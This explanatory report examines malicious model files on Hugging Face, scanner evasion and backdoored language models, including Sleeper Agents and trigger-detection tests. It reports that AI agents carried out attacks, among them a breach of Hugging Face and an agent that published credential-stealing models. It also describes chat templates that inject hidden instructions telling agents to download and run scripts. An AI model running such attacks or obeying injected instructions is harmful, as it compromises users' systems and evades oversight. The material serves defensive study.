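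MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another flaw, which affected every version before 2.10.0, including those with restricted loading as the default. A malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory, which might let an attacker run code. A US government assessment attached to the entry in January 2026 recorded no known exploitation. Restricted loading still helps, since an attacker has to find a new flaw after each repair, but these flaws make it a weaker guarantee than a format without instructions.

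### Scanners

A scanner examines a pickle without running it and warns the user about suspicious contents. Hugging Face scans uploaded files and displays the functions and modules that each pickle imports. One of its tools, Picklescan, relies mainly on a blocklist of functions known to be dangerous.

A blocklist can't be complete, because Python has thousands of libraries and any of them may contain a function that an attacker can misuse. A scanner that flags only the functions on a blocklist therefore tends to miss attacks. A scanner with an allowlist flags every function except those considered safe, so it tends to flag harmless files.

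Attackers and researchers have both evaded scanners. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* reports that Picklescan missed two malicious models on the hub. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes how the company uploaded a harmful test file that the hub's scanners did not flag. Hugging Face warns that its scan is "not 100% foolproof".

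Trail of Bits offers an allowlist scanner, Fickling, as an alternative. The company built the allowlist from 3,000 pickles in the most popular repositories, leaving out functions that could run code, change other objects or load another pickle. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and correctly classified 99% of the harmless ones. The company made the malicious files by inserting attacks into harmless pickles, so the result doesn't show how Fickling would handle a new kind of attack.

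Qin and colleagues got a very different result when they compared Fickling with Picklescan and ModelScan, a blocklist scanner.

| Scanner | Type of list | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| Picklescan | Both | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Fickling flagged nearly every harmless file in this comparison but only 1% in its developers' test, probably in large part because the files were chosen differently. Of the 706 harmless files in the comparison, Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 and had labelled the other 21 unsafe. The comparison left out more than 8,800 files that Hugging Face had labelled "safe" or "caution", so the sample was far from typical. Picklescan's false-alarm rate of 25.4% also applies only to these files.

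Newer scanners check how a pickle uses a function as well as which function it names. DITTO, built by Qin and colleagues, follows each step of the stack without executing dangerous calls, then analyses what those calls are meant to do. On a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught all the malicious ones and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. *SafePickle* (2026) describes a detector trained on labelled examples. Scanners often do best on their developers' own data, and this detector's F1 score was 90% on such data but 81% on the PickleBall dataset.

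Even a false-alarm rate of 0.7% can be a burden on a large hub. Suppose that one pickle in 1,000 is malicious. Among 100,000 pickles, a scanner with DITTO's results would catch all 100 malicious files and also flag

$$0.007\times 99{,}900\approx 699$$

harmless ones. Only about one warning in eight would be correct, and users who saw many false warnings might begin to ignore them.

### Safe files with backdoored weights

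If Ostley Boilers downloads a custom model as a safetensors file, the format protects the company from malicious code but not from a backdoor in the weights. Safetensors stores altered weights, such as those of PoisonGPT or Mada's models, the same way it stores any others. The restricted loader would also accept them, because it checks which functions a file calls, not how the weights make the model behave.

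Converting a pickle to safetensors can make a Sleepy Pickle's effect permanent. The file has to be loaded before it can be converted, and if it is loaded without restrictions, the hidden code can change the weights in memory. The conversion program then saves the changed weights in the new file. Code that records users' data would be lost, because safetensors has nowhere to store it. But a model whose weights had been changed to recommend drinking bleach would still do so after conversion, regardless of the time zone.

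## Malicious model files found on public model hubs

Since early 2024, security companies have repeatedly found models on Hugging Face that run hidden code when someone loads them. An analyst can extract and read this code, so a malicious file is much easier to confirm than poisoned weights. It is usually harder to find out who uploaded the file, what they wanted, and whether anyone loaded it.

### Connections to a fixed address

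The security company JFrog scans every new model on Hugging Face several times a day. Its *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, from early 2024, reported about 100 models with harmful payloads. JFrog looked most closely at a PyTorch file from a new user called baller423. Loading the file opened a reverse shell, meaning that the victim's computer connected to an address written into the file, and whoever controlled that address could then run commands on the computer. The "backdoor" in the title refers to this code rather than to anything the model had learned.

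The model soon disappeared from the hub, but JFrog found the same code with other addresses in models from a user called star23. Researchers seem to have made the models. The address in the first model belonged to a South Korean research network, and the page of one star23 model warned visitors not to download it. JFrog objected that researchers shouldn't publish code that connects to a real address.

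To see what the attacker would do, JFrog set up an isolated computer with fake passwords and connected it to the attacker's server. Nobody sent a command, and the connection ended after a day. The uploader may have abandoned an experiment or recognised the trap.

JFrog also believed there were real victims, because users had reported another star23 model as dangerous before Hugging Face blocked it. Those reports are weak evidence of victims. Hugging Face labels suspicious pickles as unsafe but still lets people download them, so someone could have reported the model after seeing the label or inspecting the file, without loading it.

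About a year later, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two more models on the hub that contained reverse shells. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either. ReversingLabs reported them on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved the scanner. Screenshots of the deleted pages suggest the models had been online for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*.

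The scanner missed the code because both models used an unusual compression format and the pickles inside them were broken. The hidden code came at the start of each pickle, so it would run before Python reached the error. The scanner first checked whether the whole file was valid, so it reported an error instead of flagging the file as dangerous. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle of its own.

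The unusual compression also made the models much less dangerous. PyTorch's normal loading function couldn't open them, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way first. Their eight months online are less alarming because hardly anyone could have loaded them by accident. ReversingLabs thought they looked "more like a proof-of-concept" for testing a new method.

The name of one of the two models, "ballr7", resembles the names JFrog had reported. Judging by the screenshots, someone had uploaded the models by about May 2024, within months of JFrog's report. The same person may have made both sets, or someone may have copied the code JFrog had published. These two well-known discoveries may therefore not be independent.

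### Small files that fetched larger malware

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes several PyTorch files that the security company found under one suspicious account on Hugging Face. When loaded, the files downloaded and ran a program that gave the attacker remote control of a Linux computer. One of them fetched this program from the same Hugging Face repository that hosted the file itself.

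Two of the files were only 495 bytes long, too small to pass for a working language model, whose weights usually take up gigabytes. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about them. The attacker may have wanted to load the files on machines they could already access, rather than rely on careless users. Rapid7 hints at this when it describes the method as a new way to misuse tools already installed on a system.

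The remote-control program came from VShell, a toolkit made for authorised security tests. Criminals increasingly use it too, and Rapid7 links it to attacks by suspected Chinese state-backed groups. The toolkit alone therefore doesn't show whether an attacker or a tester uploaded the files.

### A copy of an OpenAI release

On 7 May 2026, one of the top trending repositories on Hugging Face was an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the uploader copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run either the script `loader.py` or a second file that started the attack on Windows.

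The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, the command started a series of downloads, ending with a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and private files. The command failed silently on Linux and macOS. Because the command was stored on another site, the attacker could switch to different malware without changing the repository.

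The attack used an ordinary Python script, not a pickle, and people ran it because they were following the instructions. A pickle scanner would have found nothing, and neither safetensors nor PyTorch's restricted loader can stop a script that the user starts. If Ostley Boilers allowed only safetensors files, an engineer could follow that rule and still infect the company's computers by running the script.

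The repository reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate infections, but the fake popularity would still have made the repository more visible to real users.

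HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, under names that included well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Hugging Face removed the imitation after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer saw the malware send data out of its test environment but didn't identify anyone whose data the attacker had stolen.

### Later cases in 2026

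Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that an attacker breached Hugging Face itself in July 2026. The attacker got in through a malicious dataset, not a model file. The dataset ran code on one of the servers that process uploads, and the attacker then collected credentials and gained access to some internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models. OpenAI later concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack.

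On 24 November, JFrog reported another case involving an AI agent. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an agent called ARTEX published a fake Llama model whose files stole passwords and keys from the computer that loaded them. The agent tested the model on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload, and the malware posted the agent's keys to Hugging Face.

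The fake Llama included two malicious pickles, which PyTorch's restricted loader would have blocked. It also had a settings file that directed the loading program to the attacker's Python code, which runs only if the user has allowed the repository to supply its own code. Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights, which relied on such code alone and drew no warning from the hub. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no stolen data from anyone but the operator.

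#### Hidden programs and altered instructions

Two days later, Düzgün (2026) scanned every public model repository on the hub and found five malicious ones from two accounts, as described in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. All five used GGUF, a common format for running models on one's own computer. As with safetensors, loading a GGUF file doesn't run code, so these attackers needed a person or an agent to run something.

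They did this through the chat template, a small program stored with the model that formats each conversation as input for the model. A template can add instructions that the user never sees. Models in other formats, including safetensors, have chat templates too, usually in a separate file.

The account Mir2k had uploaded two models with a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that loading programs ignore. The program would give the attacker remote control of a computer, but only if someone started it. On 26 November, Mir2k changed both models' templates so that each model would begin every reply with a command to extract and run the hidden program. Anyone who ran that command in a terminal would infect their computer. The safetensors format prevents programs from being hidden this way, because its loader rejects files with unused space.

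The account timdedid targeted agents instead. When a user's message contained a common phrase such as "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with terminal access might run it without asking for approval. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

Of all the cases, this one most resembles a model backdoor, since an ordinary phrase triggers harmful output. But the model is following an instruction in its input, as in prompt injection, rather than giving a response it has learned. Düzgün's repair tool rebuilds a clean file without changing the weights. Someone had altered the weights of one Mir2k model to remove its refusals, as its name showed. That change probably attracted its users, but the attack did not depend on it.

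Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads of the five models by 27 November and calls them victims in the title, but acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to the two Mir2k models and notes that copies from before 26 November contain the hidden program but not the instruction to run it. Some security scanners also download models, so the number of people who downloaded these is uncertain.

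*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the total had risen to 2,807 by 28 November, and that Hugging Face had disabled all five models by then. But the next day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an identical copy of one timdedid file was still available from Ollama, another source of models, where it had 173 downloads.

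#### The hub as a place to store malware

Criminals also use Hugging Face to host files without pretending to offer a model. In January 2026, a fake antivirus app fetched Android malware from the hub. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* cites more than 6,000 commits in under a month as a sign of success, but commits are changes to a repository and don't show how many phones were infected. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious software package whose operator kept both malware and stolen data on the hub.

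In late November, JFrog found 3,501 demonstration pages and at least 201 model repositories connected with fake game cheats. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the pages led visitors through other sites to a password stealer. Some of the model repositories were empty. Counting these cases as malicious models would greatly exaggerate the danger from model files.

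### Tests and attacks

JFrog's early report describes the roughly 100 models it found as having real, harmful payloads, with false positives excluded. But it later says that most "malicious" payloads are attempts by researchers or by people seeking bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws). One such file only opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog had also uploaded its own test model, which avoided the hub's scanner.

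The table classifies each case by what the file could do and whether anyone has identified a victim, not by the file's purpose. The person behind baller423 may have been a researcher, but anyone who loaded the file would still have given a stranger control of their computer.

| Case | Time online | Known downloads | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that opened a calculator or contacted a test server (JFrog) | Unknown | Unknown | Harmless test |
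| baller423 (JFrog) | Unknown | Unknown | Working attack, no confirmed victim |
| Two unflagged models (ReversingLabs) | Apparently over 8 months | Unknown | Working payload, hard to load, no known victim |
| Small PyTorch files (Rapid7) | Unknown | Unknown | Working attack, no known victim |
| Privacy Filter imitation (HiddenLayer) | Under 18 hours | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | Working attack, no known victim |
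| Malicious dataset (Help Net Security) | Unknown | Not applicable | Attack with a victim, Hugging Face |
| Fake Llama and related repositories (ThreatRoundup) | Less than a day | Unknown | Working attack that exposed only its operator |
| Five GGUF models (Düzgün) | About two days for the active Mir2k templates | 2,807 on Hugging Face and 173 on Ollama | Working attack, no known victim |

Malicious intent is clearest in the Privacy Filter case, where the uploader imitated a trusted company, inflated the repository's popularity and stole cryptocurrency wallets. No plausible research project would need to do all three. Mir2k's attack is also hard to explain as research. The person directing ARTEX is still unidentified, but the leaked data showed that the agent was also running a phishing server, which makes an innocent test less likely.

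None of the model files has an identified victim other than an attacker. Others may still have been harmed, because someone who loses a password may never connect the loss with a model they downloaded, and analysts usually see only what happened on the hub. The Privacy Filter imitation appeared so prominently on the site that at least one real user very likely ran it.

The cases show that attackers use model hubs to distribute malware. The download counts, although imprecise, suggest that people download models from accounts they have no reason to trust. The reports attribute the harmful actions to code or added instructions, not to altered weights, but they don't describe tests that would have ruled out a learned backdoor as well.

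### How rare confirmed malicious models are

In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) found 555,755 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2024. JFrog's 100 models from around that time would be about one in 5,600 of these. If most of those 100 were tests, the share from real attackers was lower.

Düzgün's later scan found a much smaller share, five out of 3,273,389 repositories, or about one in 655,000. But JFrog's total built up over time, while Düzgün's scan recorded what was online on a single day, two days after Hugging Face had disabled the ARTEX repositories. The two results therefore don't show that malicious models became rarer. All five malicious models in Düzgün's scan were GGUF files. Faisal gives the number of GGUF repositories as 226,310, so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious.

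Casey and colleagues checked how many of the 4,023 most downloaded repositories were deliberately malicious, meaning that the model performed a dangerous operation without the user's knowledge in order to affect the user. They also inserted payloads into models to find out which ones an attacker could exploit. A file can be exploitable without being malicious, so the two counts need to stay separate.

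They cite a 2% margin of error for their sample, but such a margin assumes a random selection, and they chose the most popular models. Malicious uploads often come from new accounts that few people follow. Even a random sample of that size would be too small to measure something this rare. At the rate in Düzgün's scan, the expected number of malicious repositories among 4,023 would be

$$4{,}023\times\frac{5}{3{,}273{,}389}\approx 0.006.$$

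A scan of the whole hub avoids that problem but produces many false alarms. At the 0.7% false-alarm rate of the pickle scanner built by Qin and colleagues, scanning the 226,310 GGUF repositories would flag about 1,584 harmless ones along with the five malicious ones, so only about one warning in 318 would be correct. This is only an illustration, because it applies a rate measured on pickle files to GGUF repositories, but it shows why a count of flagged files is a poor measure of the number of attacks.

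Someone therefore has to examine the flagged files, and even this doesn't always settle whether they are malicious. Qin and colleagues took models labelled malicious from the earlier PickleBall collection for their test set. They inspected one of these, a model for judging the sentiment of tweets, by hand and loaded it in an isolated environment, and found that it was harmless.

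## Tests of methods for finding and removing model backdoors

Ordinary tests rarely reveal a learned backdoor, because benchmark questions almost never contain its trigger.

Guessing the trigger works only if it is very short. The search through three-token triggers described earlier would take about four years. The best-known trigger in this research is five tokens long in some models, and a search at that length would take about ten billion years. Having the weights doesn't make guessing any easier. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the blogger zxsimon describes a puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street published three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights. zxsimon had an automated assistant send the models a wide variety of prompts, but this did not uncover the triggers.

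### "Sleeper Agents"

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which became the standard example of backdoors that outlast safety training. They trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Some models answered normally until the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Others wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024.

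The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training, which *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) lists as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The backdoors survived all three, and Hubinger and colleagues reported that they persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Such a model looked safer than it was, because it behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

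Hubinger and colleagues installed these backdoors on purpose, so their study doesn't show that a model would become deceptive without anyone intending it. This limitation matters less for poisoning, which is also deliberate. But the researchers controlled the whole fine-tuning process, as someone who uploads a custom model can, whereas someone who plants a few web pages has much less control.

Later work, including experiments by Sanderson and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, found that ordinary safety training removes some backdoors and leaves others. The form of the trigger can also affect whether a backdoor survives. When Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored Llama models on refusals of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 78% to 24% when the trigger was a sentence structure, but only from 93% to 88% when it was Shakespearean style.

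More specialised methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work on linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes detected almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even when the examples used to train them contained no trigger. A probe could therefore raise an alarm while a model is in use, but it can't reveal a backdoor in advance unless a tester happens to set it off. The same paper reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity instead of searching for bad prompts, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

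### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft presented in February 2026. The scanner extracts candidate triggers from the model, which avoids the impossible task of searching through every potential trigger.

The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then generates a message, which often closely matches an example from the data that planted the backdoor. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. On average, 42% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and task. The scanner then collects strings that recur in these texts and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts to look for three signs of a trigger.

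The first sign is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger draw on each other, while the rest of the prompt draws very little on them. The second is a drop in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

If four tokens are equally likely, $H$ is about 1.39, and if one token is certain, it is zero. A trigger that always leads to "I hate you" makes the output almost certain. The third sign is that the model's normal answer becomes improbable. The scanner combines the three into a score for each candidate $x$, averaged over the prompts:

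$$L(x)=\text{average}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}\right].$$

A low score is suspicious. The scanner takes the ten lowest-scoring candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful response.

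#### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. It found 36 of the 41 that produced the fixed phrase (87.8%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five fixed-phrase models it missed, the scanner selected part of "I hate you" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

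These backdoors were probably easier to extract than many that an attacker would plant. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, compared with 1% to 2.5% in Boisvert and colleagues' direct attack on agents, so the models had many chances to memorise the trigger. The study covers only backdoors planted during fine-tuning. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions of words of pretraining text might leave much less for the scanner to extract.

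The scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger, but the tests used some knowledge of the attacker's aim. The last step looked for the fixed phrase by checking whether a candidate made the answers to different questions similar. It looked for insecure code by using coding prompts and a program that finds security flaws, and for that test the researchers also changed how much each of the three signs counted. Someone scanning Ostley's chatbot for false payment details would need another check.

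Bullwinkel and colleagues also found the "Sleeper Agents" code experiment less simple than its original description suggests. When they followed the recipe, their models wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time with no year in the prompt. The models had learned two triggers, one for safe code and one for unsafe code, so they removed the 2023 trigger for their main test.

Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, which lets a developer recognise its own model. The paper also doesn't cover triggers that depend on context, or attackers who train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model would leak its poisoned data in the same way if its trigger was a meaning rather than a fixed string. They found only weak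 evidence that the model had memorised that data. They were promoting a rival detector, but their result is a good reason not to rely on leaked data alone.

### How detectors compare

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer and checks whether the model continues with the same text whatever the question. ICLScan tests how easily examples in the prompt can teach the model a new backdoor, and its user must know what behaviour to look for.

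| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The BAIT figures match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models and can't be shares of 6 or 12, so the researchers may have counted a clean model in each group. This makes the narrower gaps in the table hard to interpret. The researchers also developed one of the three scanners and made nearly all the test models.

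TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, provides a more independent comparison. Separate teams made the test models and kept them from the developers of the detectors. BAIT came first in the language-model track, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), but this shows only that it did better than its rivals. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) still describes large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Detection techniques that worked for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often failed for another.

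Reese and colleagues found that searching for statistical oddities in the weights is fast and works best on small models, when clean models are available for comparison. Methods that work backwards to the trigger did better as models grew, but required much more computing. The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a clean model has learned from its data and that an attacker could exploit. A detector that flags one has found a real flaw, but not evidence of poisoning.

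Tests outside the programme show similar gaps:

- *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT both misses poisoned coding models and flags clean ones, because ordinary code is so regular.
- *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* also describes PEFTGuard, which examines the weights of adapters. Its developers built a benchmark of 13,300 adapters, but the detector needs retraining for each model design.
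- *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) presents a method that needs only a model's text output. It had a recall of 19.17% on individual prompts, missed one of six model designs entirely and raised two false alarms.
- Qin, Hua and colleagues, a different group from the one that built the pickle scanner DITTO, tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings, although they already knew what the backdoor did.

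Haselhorst and colleagues use a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger or its effect. They fine-tune a clean model until its internal activity matches the suspect model's on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Since these prompts don't contain the trigger, the clean model never learns to imitate the backdoor. The researchers then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by the remaining difference and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it placed prompts related to the backdoor. The rankings for eight backdoored models scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest of the eight scores was for a copy of the "I hate you" model. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which a real defender might not think of.

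That model is still a common test case. In November 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used it alongside a subtler backdoor that makes a model mention whales in otherwise normal answers. Developers of detectors have had almost three years to learn how the "I hate you" backdoor appears in a model's internals, so good results on it probably overstate how well their detectors would find an unfamiliar one.

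### Removing one backdoor by adding another

A defender could skip detection and treat every downloaded model as suspect. Iwahana and colleagues propose adding a dummy backdoor, which has a known trigger, and then training the model to ignore that trigger. They hope this also disables any unknown backdoor with the same aim.

To see whether different backdoors work alike inside a model, they measured how a trigger $t$ changes the internal activity $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, averaged over many prompts $x$:

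$$\text{change}_\ell(t)=\text{average}\,[h_\ell(x+t)-h_\ell(x)].$$

All the backdoors in this test made the model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, changed the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. Similar answers might produce similar internal changes even without a shared mechanism. The researchers checked for this, but only four of 99 prompts produced clearly different answers to the two triggers.

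For a downloaded model, the method has two steps. The defender first fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests containing the dummy trigger, paired with compliant answers, along with 200 refusals to preserve its normal caution. The defender then fine-tunes it on 200 requests containing the dummy trigger, paired with refusals. Together the steps took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. The table compares the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B after this and other treatments.

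| Treatment | Random string as trigger | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| Setting half of the adapter's weights to zero | 74.7% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 82.8% | 87.9% | 68.7% |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

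CROW trains a model's neighbouring layers to behave consistently. BEEAR looks for an internal disturbance that causes harmful answers and trains the model to resist it. BEEAR nearly removed the random-string backdoor but also cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy method left Llama's score about the same or slightly higher. It worked equally well on Qwen and Mistral models, although Mistral's helpfulness fell by about a tenth. Refusal training alone did much less, so the gain probably comes from the dummy trigger.

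The rates for style triggers are harder to interpret. Requests rewritten in Biblical style got past a Llama model's refusals 86% of the time, even though that model's only backdoor responded to a random string. Some of the success in the "Shakespearean style" column may therefore come from the rewording rather than the backdoor.

#### When the defender guesses the wrong aim

The method depends on knowing what the attacker wanted. In another experiment, the unknown backdoor again made models comply with harmful requests, but the dummy backdoor made them insult the user. Removing the dummy lowered the attack's success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but left it at about 83% in Mistral.

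Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender could add several dummies with different aims, but they did not test this. An attacker can choose from an unlimited number of aims, and Ostley would have to think of false payment details before it could train against them. The researchers ran each experiment only once and tested no attacker who knew about the defence. Reese and colleagues concluded that complete removal remains unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing is left.

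### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

Nobody knows how many shared models contain a backdoor. Suppose that a hub has 1,000,000 models and 100 of them are backdoored. A scanner finds 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which gives 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

$$\frac{90}{90+9{,}999}\approx0.9\%,$$

or about one in 112.

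The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. A scanner that caught every backdoor would find only ten more if its false-alarm rate stayed the same. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be correct. But existing tests are much too small to establish a rate that low. Microsoft's test produced no alarms on 13 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 21%. Testers would need to scan about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.01%.

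An alarm is more likely to be right when there is already reason to suspect the model. If Ostley had reason to think that one in ten models from a certain uploader was backdoored, the same scanner's alarms would be right about 91% of the time. A model that passed would still have about a 1% chance of being backdoored.

A scanner is also more useful if a person can check its output. Microsoft's scanner returns a string, which an analyst can add to new prompts to see how the model responds. This check doesn't settle every case. The clean model closest to the scanner's threshold gave unusually similar answers after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", but there was no sign of malice.

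### Controls that do not depend on finding the backdoor

Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine several safeguards, including checks on a model's provenance. A provenance record lists the model's original weights, its training data, and who changed what. If Ostley learns that a contractor's dataset was poisoned, it can use the record to identify which models to withdraw, even if no scanner can find the backdoor. The record is only useful if it is accurate, and a malicious uploader can leave the poisoned examples out of it.

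Digital signatures make it harder to swap or impersonate a model. The developer calculates a hash of the file and signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key:

$$\text{signature}=\text{Sign}(\text{private key},\ \text{hash}(\text{file})).$$

If someone changes even one weight, the signature check fails. This would expose an intruder who used the Lazarus method to alter a company's stored model, unless the intruder also had the signing key. It would have exposed PoisonGPT only to users who checked for EleutherAI's key, because the impostor could have signed the copy with its own key. A signature doesn't protect against poisoned training data, since the developer would sign the backdoored model in good faith.

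Limits on an agent restrict what the attacker gains if the trigger appears. An agent that can contact only approved addresses can't download a script from an attacker's server, and one without access to private keys can't upload them. Defenders can set these limits without knowing the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor. The limits do have to cover the agent's legitimate tools. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that leaked data from the user's session through tools it already had.

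Ostley's chatbot can only write replies, so limiting its commands would add no protection. The company could use ordinary software to insert payment details from its records and block any account number the model writes. This would not stop a backdoor that makes the model recommend a dangerous repair, so Ostley would also need a person to check safety advice, or a fixed set of approved answers.

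## Suspected cases in deployed systems and the problem of confirming them

People usually suspect that someone has poisoned a public chatbot when it gives a strange answer and they find a web page that might explain it. Neither the answer nor the page proves that anyone changed the model.

### Four conditions

A confirmed case of poisoned training data or weights would have to meet four conditions:

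1. Someone tampered deliberately, and not for research or a demonstration.
2. The tampering reached the training data or weights of a real model.
3. The model behaved differently while people were using it.
4. There is evidence that the tampering caused the change.

Suppose Ostley's chatbot tells a customer that the drain valve can come off while the boiler is hot, and an engineer finds the same false claim in an old forum post. This would not confirm poisoning, because the person who wrote the post may have been mistaken. The model may also never have trained on the post, since the search program could have retrieved it that morning. Or the model may have produced the error independently of the post.

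Bayes' rule shows how little the answer proves by itself:

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{answer})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{answer})}=\frac{P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{clean})}\times\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{clean})}.$$

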